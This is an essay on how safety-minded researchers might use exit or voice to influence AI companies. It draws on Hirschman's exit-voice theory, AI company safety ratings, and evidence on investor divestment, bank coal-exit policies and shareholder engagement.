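# Engagement versus exit: where safety-minded staff have leverage over AI companies

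## Staying, leaving and choosing between AI companies: the terms

People who worry about the dangers of advanced AI often have the skills to build it, and the companies building it want to hire them. A safety researcher might have three job offers. The first is from a company that trains very capable AI models and publishes little about how it tests them. The second is from a competitor with a large safety team and detailed public rules on when a model is too dangerous to release. The third is from an independent evaluator, an organisation such as METR or Apollo Research that tests companies' models for dangerous abilities. The first company seems to need the researcher most. The second offers stronger colleagues and, probably, managers who listen. The evaluator offers more freedom to criticise both companies.

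This choice involves three decisions that people often treat as one. Whether to work at any frontier AI company (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) depends on whether the safety work done there outweighs the help it gives to the rest of the business. Which company to join depends on how the companies differ. Whether to stay is a decision for someone already inside, who has colleagues' trust, knows things that outsiders do not, and can resign publicly, stating what is wrong. A good argument about one of these decisions may be useless for another. Someone who believes that the whole industry moves too fast has a reason to prefer the evaluator, but that belief does not help in choosing between two companies. And a person who regrets joining may still do more good by staying, since whatever harm came of joining is already done.

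80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, published a long review in 2023 of work at leading AI companies, mainly about whether to join one at all. The organisation was "really not sure" about the choice between OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and said the people it had consulted held strong opinions and disagreed substantially. The first commenter objected that the choice of company surely mattered. 80,000 Hours also advised readers to keep six to twelve months of living costs saved so that they could afford to leave.

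### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual vocabulary for these decisions comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examines what people do when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. They can exit by withdrawing from it, as when customers buy elsewhere, employees resign or investors sell their shares. Refusing to join also counts as exit. Or they can use voice, which means trying to change the organisation while remaining part of it. Managers learn little from exit, because lost customers show that something is wrong but, unlike complaints, give little idea what.

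Hirschman uses "loyalty" to mean the attachment that makes people slow to leave. *The Problem of Public Schools in a Liberal Democracy* (Labaree, 2021) explains that loyalty can be rational because it gives the organisation time to correct itself before it fails, and because people who find it hard to leave are more likely to stay and push for change.

Two of Hirschman's claims apply directly to AI staff. The first is that the possibility of exit can strengthen voice. If an employee could easily leave and the company would miss them, ignoring their complaint risks losing them. Both conditions have to hold. An employee with no savings cannot credibly threaten to leave, and a company with many good applicants may not mind if they do. The second claim is that someone who carries out the threat gives up the voice it was meant to support, although departures sometimes embolden the people who remain.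 Hirschman later acknowledged that this happened in East Germany in 1989, where mass emigration drove people who wanted to stay to protest in the streets.

The other claim is that when exit is easy, an organisation can lose the people most likely to speak up. Hirschman developed it while trying to explain why Nigeria's railways did so badly against competition from trucks. According to the Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, the commercial shippers, who had the most reason to complain and the most weight when they did, quickly moved their freight to the roads, and the managers of the subsidised state railway did not much care about the lost revenue. Hirschman saw the same danger in public schools when the parents who care most about quality move their children to private ones. In a text reprinted by the journal *The Social Contract*, Hirschman (1994) wrote that voice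 was "fatally weakened" by the exit of such people. This happens only if the most concerned members leave first and their leaving does not hurt the organisation enough to force a change. It would apply to an AI company if its most worried researchers left early and the company could replace them with less worried ones.

These claims conflict, and the theory alone does not show which will hold in a given company. Voice seems most likely to work where people could leave but mostly stay.

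Hirschman also had customers largely in mind, and employees have less room to complain because managers have authority over them and may treat critics as disloyal. Loyal employees, whom Hirschman expected to speak up, may therefore keep quiet. To account for this, some scholars of employment add toleration to his scheme, for people who see the problem, stay, and say nothing. The number of safety staff who stay at a company is thus a poor measure of how much they voice their concerns.

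Investors have the same options under different names. Exit is called divestment, and means selling or refusing to hold a company's shares or debt. Voice is called engagement, and means trying to change the company through letters, meetings, resolutions and votes.

### Leverage, and what a researcher can withhold

Leverage means the expected change in a company's conduct, weighted by how much that conduct matters, that one person's choice causes. For the choice to join, it comes to

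leverage = *w* × (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

where *C*₁ is how safely the company can be expected to behave if the person joins, *C*₀ is how safely it can be expected to behave if the person does not, and *w* is the weight, which is larger for a company whose models could do more damage.

People tend to forget that *C*₀, the company's conduct without the researcher, usually includes the work of whoever else would take the job. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not. Suppose the researcher would find ten serious faults a year in a company's models before release, and the next applicant would find eight. The researcher's leverage is then two faults a year, before weighting. If the next applicant cared less about safety and found only three, the leverage would be seven. A fuller account would also count the work the rejected applicant does elsewhere,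 perhaps at the evaluator.

Skilled work is the most obvious thing a researcher can give or withhold. Safety staff (employees who work to reduce the dangers of their company's AI systems) test models, build safeguards and study how models go wrong. Some of this work is commercially useful. 80,000 Hours gave the example of aligning existing language models (getting them to behave as their makers intend), which also makes them better products. Withholding such work costs a company money, which gives the threat of exit some force, but it also leaves the products less safe.

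Staff also have inside information. They see test results, near misses and internal arguments that a company does not have to publish, and they can warn senior managers, a regulator or the press. How useful the information is depends on whether any of those people can act on it and on what the employee's contract and the law allow.

Well-known safety researchers also lend a company respectability. Employing them makes it look more trustworthy to regulators, customers and new recruits, even if managers ignore all their advice, and the effect grows with the researchers' reputations. Critics call the result safety-washing. One commenter on the 80,000 Hours review accused effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, of having "contributed massively" to it. The commenter offered no measurement, and respectability is very hard to measure.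 But lending it is a real drawback of voice, and it can make *C*₁ − *C*₀ negative if a trusted team helps a company escape scrutiny that would have changed its conduct.

### Leaders and laggards

A leader is a company whose safety practices are among the best of its peers, though they may still be inadequate. A laggard is a company whose safety practices are well below those of its strongest peers. Several groups publish ratings that help to identify leaders and laggards. The broadest recent one is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition appeared in July. The institute sorted evidence on nine companies into 37 indicators across six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades for the domains within their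 expertise, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades in each domain, then averaged the domains.

A narrower rating covers only companies' written promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, their policies for finding and controlling catastrophic risks. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%.

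| Company | Future of Life Institute: overall grade, July 2026 | Grade in previous edition | Existential safety grade, July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues: framework score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | D+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | F | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | none published |
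| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | none published |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | none published |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not rated | F | none published |

On these figures, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead, Meta is in the middle, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral are most clearly behind. But the experts found that even the three leaders, along with Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models came near a danger threshold. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, so a researcher who picks a company for its rank may find the rank out of date within months of starting.

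More fundamentally, both ratings can mislead because they depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify company claims, must assume that official reports are truthful, and struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. One of its indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, which xAI, for the first time, did not. A framework score can also overrate a company that promises more than it does. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety report, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

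Scores also depend on what each rater measures. Meta ranks slightly ahead of Google DeepMind on written commitments because its framework describes threats and monitoring more explicitly, while Google DeepMind's relies on discretionary phrases. AI Lab Watch, which looked at a wider range of practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft 18%, but the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had earlier given it 75% against a list of best-practice policies. Percentages from different raters are therefore not comparable, and the order in the middle of the table deserves little trust. The top looks firmer, with Anthropic and OpenAI first and second in both ratings.

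Small differences in the index also deserve little weight. OpenAI's 2.28 is two hundredths short of a C+, and the institute's document lists it as a C in the table and a C+ in the text. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far they disagreed. Existential safety, which covers preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, makes up only a sixth of the overall score. It is probably the most relevant column for someone who worries mainly about losing control of such systems, but six of the nine companies have the same failing grade in it.

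The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and Stelling and colleagues scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The index's experts criticised the replacement for retreating on pauses. Both raters also have interests in the subject. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute issued an open letter calling for a pause in training large models, which drew 30,000 signatures, according to TIME. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind the framework scores, had helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third in them. These facts don't show that the grades are wrong, but they are a reason to read the evidence behind them.

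For the researcher with the job offers, the index's largest gap is that it may undervalue safety culture, which the institute admits is hard to observe. The governance domain comes closest to measuring whether employees can change a company by speaking up. Anthropic has a B there, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+, and no other company scores above a D-. The experts' reasons are more useful than the grades. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. Meta has a reasonable policy on paper but actively enforces a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticism of the company. A low grade shows that a company has much to improve, but not whether it would let a new employee improve it, and the argument over where to work depends largely on that.

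### Why investors are worth consulting

Direct evidence on that point is thin. There are only a handful of frontier AI companies, they employ far fewer safety staff than a single large firm has shareholders, and nobody can observe the same company with and without a particular resignation. The evidence on investors is better because they have sold shares in, or put pressure on, many companies over decades, and economists can compare the companies they targeted with similar ones they left alone.

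Much of the research on divestment examines how it affects a company's cost of capital, the return that investors require before they fund the company. Economists measure changes in the cost of capital in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. To estimate the effect on the company's conduct, they also need an impact elasticity, which is how much the harm it does changes when its cost of capital changes. Some of these results may not carry over from money to labour, but they do include measurements of how much changes when people who object to a company withdraw from it, and when they stay and argue.

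## What divestment does to companies

An investor who sells a company's shares takes no money from the company. The company got its money when it first issued the shares, and in later sales the cash comes from the buyer. If a university sells $10 million of shares in a coal producer, the producer's bank balance doesn't change. Any effect the sale has on the company's conduct is indirect.

In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, the finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen (2025) consider two ways that selling shares might change how a company behaves. The new owner might press the company harder than the old one did. They think this is unlikely, because the old owner sold over concerns about the company's behaviour and the buyer presumably minds less. Otherwise, the sale can only have an effect by changing the company's cost of capital.

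### From a sale to a cancelled project

Investors who divest have to sell their shares to other investors, who already hold as many as they want at the current price and will buy more only at a discount. If a share earns $10 a year and trades at $100, its return is 10%. If the price must fall to $98 to attract a buyer, the same $10 is a return of 10.2%. Anyone who puts new money into the company will now expect that higher return too, so the company's cost of capital has risen by 0.2 percentage points.

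Now suppose the company was planning a plant that would cost $100 million and earn $10.1 million a year. The plant was worth building when capital cost 10%, but at 10.2% it loses money, so a company that follows textbook finance will drop it. If the investors who sold then buy shares in cleaner companies, those companies' cost of capital falls, and some of their unprofitable projects become profitable. Over many years the dirty companies should shrink relative to the clean ones.

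But a plant that would earn $12 million a year gets built either way. Divestment cancels only the projects that were barely profitable enough to build, and their number depends on how much the cost of capital rises. In *Beliefs about the climate impact of green investing*, Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2025) found that retail investors were much more optimistic about that impact than academic experts, whose most common estimate was 0%. This was apparently because the retail investors neglected how financial markets would have to transmit the impact.

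### How far the cost of capital moves

Berk and van Binsbergen derive an approximation for the size of the effect. They imagine a stock market in which some investors refuse to hold dirty companies and everyone else cares only about risk and return. Divestment then widens the gap in the cost of capital between dirty and clean companies by

rise ≈ *P* × *D* × *s*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − *ρ*²)

*P* is the market risk premium, the extra return that investors want for holding shares instead of safe assets, historically about 6% a year. *D* is the dirty companies' share of the stock market's value, *s* is the share of invested money that belongs to investors who refuse to hold those companies, and *ρ* is the correlation between the returns of dirty and clean stocks. The formula also assumes that dirty stocks are about as volatile as the market, which is roughly true.

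The term *s*/(1 − *s*) describes how much the remaining investors have to absorb. If investors holding 2% of the money leave, the rest need to increase their holdings of dirty stocks by only about a fiftieth. If 80% of the money leaves, each remaining dollar has to replace four that left. The correlation matters because buyers dislike the extra risk of holding more of a stock. When dirty and clean stocks rise and fall together, an investor can swap one for the other with little change in risk, and so asks for little discount. The term 1 − *ρ*² is the part of the dirty stocks' ups and downs that clean stocks do not share.

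For their baseline, Berk and van Binsbergen sorted US companies with the FTSE4Good US index, which lists companies that meet certain environmental and social standards. Companies outside it made up 27% of the market, and their returns had a correlation of 0.93 with those inside it. About 2% of mutual fund money was in socially conscious funds. Multiplying 6% by 0.27, 0.0204 and 0.135 gives about 0.44 basis points. On the $100 million plant, that raises the yearly earnings needed to break even by about $4,400. A set of slides from 2023 by Berk and van Binsbergen also tried less favourable assumptions:

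| Assumption | Money that divests (*s*) | Dirty share of market (*D*) | Correlation (*ρ*) | Rise in cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.44 basis points |
| Highest industry estimate of socially conscious money | 33% | 27% | 0.93 | 10.6 basis points |
| "Dirty" means stocks that no socially conscious mutual fund holds | 2% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.79 basis points |

The slightly different figures people often quote come from an earlier draft. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, an interview about that draft, Berk put the baseline at 0.35 basis points. The figure rose to 8 basis points using an estimate of socially conscious money from the US SIF Foundation, a trade group that promotes such investing. Berk thought that estimate was almost certainly too high, and that even 8 basis points was too little to affect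 companies' investment decisions.

The effect grows slowly at first and then very fast as more investors divest. In the interview, Berk said that at least 86% of investors would have to divest to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point. In the published version, the threshold for a significant effect is over 80%, and the baseline inputs above give about 82% for a one-point increase. A campaign that persuaded a tenth of all investors to divest would be unusually successful, but it would raise the cost of capital by about 2.5 basis points.

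Berk and van Binsbergen then looked for the effect in real prices, using FTSE4Good's records from 2002 to 2021 to test how a company's share price moved in the quarter when it entered or left the index. If socially conscious investing mattered, the price should rise on entry and fall on exit. The average change was 24 basis points (0.24%), which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The implied change in the cost of capital is far smaller, because a small change in the return investors require moves a share price a lot. If a stock's price falls by about 0.25% for each extra basis point of required return, a price change of 24 basis points implies a change of roughly one basis point in that return.

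This agrees with the formula, but it tests divestment only on a small scale. In 2021 the largest social index fund held about $12 billion, in a US stock market worth about $50 trillion. Nobody has seen what happens when half the market refuses a stock. The estimates are also imprecise. The long-run difference in returns between companies inside and outside the index changed sign between versions of the test.

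Berle, He and Ødegaard (2022), however, studied companies placed on an exclusion list and called the cost to them "not trivial". The companies most likely to get off the list were those with low environmental and social scores when they were excluded, which had the most room to improve, and those with fast-growing revenue, which probably needed capital more. This is consistent with the idea that some companies will change to get investors back.

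### South Africa and the argument from stigma

The campaign against apartheid South Africa gave economists an early chance to test what divestment does to companies. By the end of the 1980s about 150 educational institutions had divested, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) ran an event study, looking for unusual movements in share prices around ten political events between March 1985 and October 1986. Neither the announcement of political and shareholder pressure nor companies' own decisions to leave South Africa had much discernible effect on the value of banks and corporations with operations there. They suggested that the boycott had mainly passed shares and operations on to investors and countries that cared less.

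Ivo Welch, one of the three, later made the same point about a much stronger measure, the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986, which imposed trade embargoes, currency sanctions and limits on bank lending. He said in a lecture that the Johannesburg Stock Exchange showed no statistically significant change in response, according to the Daily Bruin (2014), a student newspaper in Los Angeles.

The result is weaker evidence than it first appears, since Teoh, Welch and Wazzan attribute it partly to how little business the companies did in South Africa. A bank that earns a tiny fraction of its profits in a country will not lose much value over its business there, whatever its shareholders do. Divestment could affect a company differently if its main business is the target.

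Sam Appel, a student campaigner who attended the lecture, raised another objection, that divestment is a political tool and was never meant to work through prices. On this view, a public sale matters because it marks the company as disreputable, which can make it easier for politicians to act against the company and harder for the company to find partners. Campaigners usually call this stigma. The event study is relevant to this claim because share prices reflect whatever traders expect, including new laws. If traders had thought the campaign would lead to serious costs for these companies, the shares should have fallen as the campaign grew stronger.

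But share prices don't measure a government's standing in the world, and the campaign may have weakened apartheid without costing any American shareholder a measurable sum. Neither Welch nor Appel quantified stigma, which is about as hard to measure as the respectability that well-known researchers lend to an AI company. The stigma argument deserves some weight, particularly for targets that depend on political goodwill, but it doesn't support the claim that divestment deprives companies of money.

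### What a polluter does when capital costs more

Sceptics doubt that divestment makes capital more expensive for polluters. If it does, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) argue in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, the higher cost might make the polluters worse, though most people who divest assume it would be a success.

To estimate impact elasticities, they measured a company's environmental impact by its greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue, counting emissions from its own equipment and from the electricity and heat it buys. A negative elasticity means that a company gets dirtier as its capital gets more expensive. Their data cover more than 3,000 large companies from 2002 to 2020. For each year, they sorted the companies into fifths and called the dirtiest fifth "brown" and the cleanest "green".

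For the same revenue, the average brown company emits 261 times as much as the average green one. Hartzmark and Shue measure changes in tons rather than percentages because a green company could cut its emissions to zero with little effect on the atmosphere.

Two American companies illustrate how divestment could increase emissions. Travelers, an insurer, emitted 33,477 tons of carbon in 2021, about one ton per million dollars of revenue. Martin Marietta, which makes cement and other heavy building materials, emitted about 5.1 million tons, or roughly 1,000 tons per million dollars. The usual sustainable investing strategy is to buy Travelers and avoid Martin Marietta. But if Travelers stopped emitting altogether, the reduction would equal less than 1% of Martin Marietta's emissions, and an insurer is unlikely to develop a cleaner way to make cement. Martin Marietta had spent money on cleaner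 production and cut its emissions per ton of cement from 0.84 tons in 2016 to 0.77 in 2019. If a shortage of money made it give up its gains since 2016, its emissions would rise by about a million tons a year, thirty times what Travelers emits.

It is hard to test whether this happens more generally, because a company's cost of capital often moves with other things that affect its emissions, such as demand for its products. Hartzmark and Shue began with share returns, reasoning that a company whose shares have done well can raise money more cheaply. Brown companies cut their emissions per dollar of revenue after good years and raised them after bad ones, while green companies barely changed. The pattern held when Hartzmark and Shue instead used the return of the rest of each company's industry, which the company's own environmental decisions should hardly affect.

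A good year for an industry brings in more cash as well as cheaper capital, so they then used three proxies meant to isolate the financial part:

- The implied cost of capital, which is the return that would reconcile a company's share price with its expected future cash flows. A change in it picks out the part of a price movement that comes from investors requiring a different return.
- Financial distress combined with an industry-wide shock. When an industry does well, companies that were struggling to pay the interest on their debts should see their cost of capital fall more than healthy ones do.
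- Dividends combined with investors' appetite for them. At times when investors particularly want dividends, companies that pay high ones can raise money more cheaply, for reasons that have little to do with how well the business is running.

All three gave the same result, with large negative elasticities for brown companies and elasticities near zero for green ones. According to The Evidence-Based Investor, the 2026 version also uses long-term debt that happened to fall due during the 2007 credit crisis, and that test supports this result. Each proxy is imperfect, but such different ones are unlikely to share the same flaw.

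The explanation is mostly timing. Cleaner production usually needs new equipment, which costs money now and pays back slowly, while carrying on as before brings in cash at once. A project that earns *C* next year, with earnings growing at a rate *g* each year after that, is worth *C*/(*r* − *g*) at a cost of capital *r*. Suppose a dirty project earns a steady $10 million a year, and a clean one earns $5 million in its first year and 5% more each year after that. At a cost of capital of 10%, both are worth $100 million. At 11%, the dirty project is worth about $91 million and the clean one about $83 million, so a manager who was indifferent between them now prefers the dirty one.

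A company close to bankruptcy has even more reason to think this way, since profits ten years away are no use to it if it fails in two. Hartzmark and Shue give the example of Ørsted, a former oil and gas company that became the world's largest developer of wind power. In late 2023 it cancelled two large wind projects off New Jersey and wrote off $4 billion. The head of its American business blamed a rise in the cost of capital.

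*Doing Good by Doing Nothing?* (Goyal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. It studied companies that joined one of 55 new stock indexes in 30 countries, which meant that funds tracking the indexes had to buy their shares. Carbon emissions fell afterwards, most of all at carbon-intensive companies, and capital spending and green patents rose. The researchers attribute this to weaker pressure to meet short-term earnings targets rather than to cheaper capital itself. Still, the findings suggest that heavy polluters clean up more when investors give them time.

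These effects are small relative to a brown company's total emissions, however. In Hartzmark and Shue's first test, a 10% return on a brown company's shares was associated with a fall of about 8 tons of emissions per million dollars of revenue over the next year. That is about 0.6% of the roughly 1,300 tons per million dollars that the average brown company emits, though the effects grow over longer periods. A typical green company emits about 5 tons per million dollars in total. Berk and van Binsbergen's test put the price effect of leaving the index at about a quarter of one percent. If a fall in price from divestment affected emissions like any other, it would add about 0.2 tons per million dollars. On present evidence, selling shares on today's scale probably does very little harm or good, because it barely changes share prices.

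Hartzmark and Shue take no position on how far sustainable investing has already moved the cost of capital. They also warn that the effect they found does not make the whole strategy counterproductive, because they measured emissions per dollar of revenue, and a polluter that can't afford to expand also produces less. An investor who wants the industry to shrink can still achieve that by making capital expensive enough, although the remaining production will be dirtier in the meantime. The results count most against divestment by investors who want polluters to reform while they go on producing.

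Companies may also respond differently when they know why their capital has become expensive. A cement maker that expects investors to return once it is cleaner has a reason to invest in cleaner kilns that it would not have after an ordinary rise in interest rates. But Hartzmark and Shue found that sustainable funds have offered little of this incentive. The funds reward large percentage cuts in emissions, which are easy for companies that emit almost nothing, and they reward green companies much more than brown ones for the same percentage cut. They also hold less of even the cleanest companies in dirty industries than a market-weighted fund would.

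### Banks that left coal

The strongest evidence that exit can work comes from lending. In 2020 the finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian mining company, said its banking relationships were strong. Three years later the same person said it was "increasingly difficult being a coal producer to attract external funding". In between, many of the world's large banks announced they would stop financing some or all coal projects.

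Green and Vallee (2025), in *Measurement and effects of bank exit policies*, studied the effects of these announcements. They scored the coal policies that 82 banks issued between 2014 and 2021 by how many types of coal financing each policy ruled out. MUFG, a large Japanese bank, scored only 0.14 out of 1 because its policy covered only new coal power plants and mountaintop-removal mines. Barclays scored 0.93 because it also planned to drop companies that got more than a certain share of their revenue from coal, and to lower that share over time.

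A fall in lending might only mean that coal companies wanted to borrow less. To rule this out, Green and Vallee compared what different banks lent to the same company in the same year, and found that banks with strict policies lent it less. They then asked whether the companies made up the difference elsewhere. For each company, they identified the banks it had borrowed from in 2009–2013, before the policies existed, and measured how strict those banks' policies later became. Two similar coal companies in the same country could have very different exposure to the policies, depending on which banks they had borrowed from years earlier.

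Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher issued 20% less debt a year. The effect was larger for small companies, miners, and companies that did little besides coal. Green and Vallee found only limited evidence that companies could replace the money with loans from other banks or by selling shares. More exposed companies were also more likely to close coal power plants after the Paris climate agreement of 2015, and emissions also fell at the plants that stayed open.

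The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimates that the policies have cut emissions by 0.62 gigatons of carbon dioxide equivalent, roughly the lifetime emissions of 12 million petrol cars. The January 2024 draft estimated a full gigaton, so the total is only a rough guide. The effect on borrowing is more secure, though a hidden difference between companies with strict banks and companies with lax ones could still undermine it. Green and Vallee looked for signs that banks had tightened their policies because their coal clients were already in decline, and found none.

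This result is very different from Berk and van Binsbergen's, mainly because loans differ from shares. Almost anyone with a brokerage account can buy a share that someone else sells, but a loan for a coal plant needs a bank that knows the business and will commit a large sum for a long time. Banks also supply new money, so a company loses funding when one refuses to lend. The banks that adopted policies had provided 60% of the coal industry's debt, compared with the 2% of mutual fund money in Berk and van Binsbergen's baseline.

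The closures are harder to reconcile with Hartzmark and Shue, who would expect polluters that are short of money to get dirtier. Part of the explanation is that Green and Vallee counted total emissions, which fall when a plant closes or runs less, even if the remaining production is no cleaner. Coal companies also have less scope than a cement maker to make the same product more cleanly, so when money runs short, their realistic options are often to keep a plant running or close it. Both findings can hold if divestment is more reliable at shrinking an industry than at making it cleaner.

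### Excluding an industry but keeping its reformers

An investor who wants reform might do better to make exclusion conditional. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2022) compares two policies in a mathematical model. Under blanket exclusion, the investor never holds a company in a dirty industry. Under "tilting", the investor generally avoids the industry but will hold a company that takes corrective action, such as investing in clean energy.

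The model has one dirty company, whose manager cares about both its share price and its underlying value. Corrective action would reduce the harm the company does, but it costs money. The company also wants to raise capital to expand, which would increase the harm. Blanket exclusion limits the expansion by keeping the share price as low as possible, but it gives the manager no reason to clean up, because the investor will stay away regardless. Edmans and colleagues compare this to paying a flat salary and hoping for hard work. Tilting gives the manager a reason to act, because the investor will buy shares if the company takes corrective action, which raises the share price. But those purchases also help a company that is still dirty to grow.

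The better policy depends on the industry. Tilting works well when the corrective action is cheap and removes a lot of the harm, and when managers care a lot about the share price. Edmans and colleagues suggest that it may suit fossil fuel companies, which can move into clean energy, and that exclusion may suit makers of controversial weapons, whose products do harm however carefully they are made. Tilting also holds up better when bargain hunters buy the shares that the responsible investor refuses, because their buying undoes more of a blanket exclusion than of a partial one.

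A promise to come back works only if managers believe it. A later version of the paper is more pessimistic about this because it drops the assumption that investors can bind themselves in advance. An investor who cares very strongly about the harm will then be tempted to stay away even after the company has reformed, because buying its shares would still help a dirty company to grow. Managers can foresee this and don't reform, so in this version companies reform only when the investor's concern is moderate. Better disclosure, which the earlier version treated as a help, can also discourage reform because share prices then reflect the cost of reform more fully.

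A model whose conclusion reverses when its assumptions change is best treated as a guide to what can go wrong. Its most useful lesson is that campaigners whose disapproval is permanent may have no influence over a company's next decision, however much the company would like to win them back.

### When exit works

The coal case shows most clearly what exit needs in order to work. First, the target must not be able to find the same capital easily elsewhere, which is the financial counterpart of low replaceability in a job. Capital is hard to replace when most providers leave at once, or when switching between them is slow and costly. Under Operation Choke Point, the US Department of Justice pressed banks to drop certain kinds of business. A study by Sachdeva and colleagues, which Green and Vallee discuss, found that the borrowers that lost their lenders fully replaced them. Only a small set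 of banks had pulled out, and others were free to step in.

For divestment to work, the company must also need outside money. A profitable company that funds its expansion from earnings may be unaffected by a higher cost of capital for years. Coal is unusually vulnerable because plants and mines cost a great deal to build and take decades to pay back. Green and Vallee expect divestment to have much less effect in industries that need little capital, and when broad policies spread the pressure thinly over many companies.

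Investors and lenders may announce an exit without carrying it out. Haushalter and colleagues studied earlier bank policies against mountaintop removal mining and found no evidence that the banks had reduced their lending to the companies concerned. Green and Vallee, who discuss that study, conclude that a commitment needs to be precise enough for outsiders to check. Even an exit that is carried out fails if the harm continues under new owners. Owners under pressure do sell polluting plants, but in a study by Duchin and colleagues the plants polluted just as much after the sale.

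Exit works better for people who want less of an activity than for people who want it done well. Shrinking an industry makes sense if the world can do without its products or get them elsewhere. Hartzmark and Shue point out that depriving agriculture of capital would mean less food, and that growth in insurance would not make up for it. An investor who wants such an industry to continue in a cleaner form has to either make a believable promise to reinvest if companies improve, or stay invested and argue for change.

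Berk favours staying, partly because it requires far fewer investors. The companies that no socially conscious mutual fund has ever bought make up about 18% of all stocks, and investors can often replace a company's management without owning a majority of its shares. Berk therefore reckons that well under 18% of investors could change how all of these companies behave by buying shares and voting, whereas 86% of investors would have to sell to raise the companies' cost of capital by one percentage point.

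## What shareholder engagement does to companies

Companies often do what their shareholders ask. But engagement only has an effect when managers do something they would not have done anyway, and in most research on engagement it is hard to tell whether that happened.

### From first letter to recorded success

An engagement usually begins when an investor's staff object to something a company does and decide what they want it to do instead. They write to the chair of the board or to senior managers, then follow up with emails, calls and meetings, nearly all of them private. If the company refuses, the investor can vote against its directors or put a proposal to all the shareholders, although American managers can usually ignore a proposal even if it wins a majority. When the engagement ends, the investor itself decides whether to record it as a success or a failure.

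Investors also differ in what they count as an engagement. BlackRock, one of the world's largest asset managers, counts any "direct interaction with the firm during which meaningful dialogue occurred". *Climate Risk Engagements* (Derrien, Garel and colleagues, 2026) reports that BlackRock held close to 7,000 such engagements about climate risk between 2020 and 2024.

*Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015), a much-cited study, used the private records of one large investor committed to responsible investment. Between 1999 and 2009, this investor opened 2,152 sequences of contact with 613 American companies. In a summary of the study, Karakaş (2015) puts the success rate at 18%. Requests about corporate governance, such as how a company elects its board, succeeded 24% of the time. Environmental and social requests succeeded 13% of the time and took more rounds of contact. Successes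 came, on average, nearly a year and a half after the first contact.

Companies' shares did 2.3% better than those of similar-sized companies in the year after the first contact. The gain was 7.1% where the engagement succeeded, and share prices did not react where it failed. This suggests that the requests did not hurt shareholders, which helps investors argue for such requests. The result is weaker evidence that granting a request made a company more valuable, because companies that were about to do well may have found it easier to agree. The study compared successes with failures, so it does not show what the companies would have done if nobody had written to them.

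*Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?* (Kölbel, Heeb and colleagues, 2020) reviewed five studies of this kind, with success rates from 18% to 60%. The 60% comes from Barko and colleagues, who studied 847 cases that a European asset manager completed between 2005 and 2014 at 660 companies around the world. A success may involve very little change. In one case, the asset manager asked a French cosmetics company about its use of palm oil, after a British retailer had banned products made with oil from unsustainable sources. The company used only a little palm oil and already bought it from sustainable plantations. It published this information, and the asset manager recorded a success.

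Just under half of the 847 cases asked only for more openness of this sort. The rest, which asked for changes to a company's operations or board, were about 16 percentage points less likely to succeed. Much of the gap between 18% and 60% probably reflects what the investors asked for and how strictly they judged the companies' responses.

Barko and colleagues had one measure that the asset manager did not control, an outside agency's ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance records. They compared each targeted company with three others similar in industry, size, valuation, profitability and rating. After an engagement, the ratings of the worst-rated targets rose relative to those of their matches, and the ratings of the best-rated targets fell. Barko and colleagues suggest that the engagements revealed new information. But extreme scores tend to move back towards the average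 even without engagement, and the matching may not have fully removed that effect.

The study is also unclear about which companies the asset manager tended to approach. Other things being equal, it was more likely to approach companies with low ratings, but the companies it approached had higher ratings on average than the companies they were matched with.

### Successes that would have happened anyway

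Asset managers who regularly meet a company's executives often know what the company is planning. Heeb and Kölbel (2024) point out in *The Impact of Climate Engagement* that these managers can ask for changes the company is already moving towards, and have a reason to, because it makes their record look good. Their success rate then reflects how well they know the companies rather than how much they change them. Comparing each company with another of the same size in the same industry doesn't remove this selection bias, because researchers can't match companies on plans that only insiders know about.

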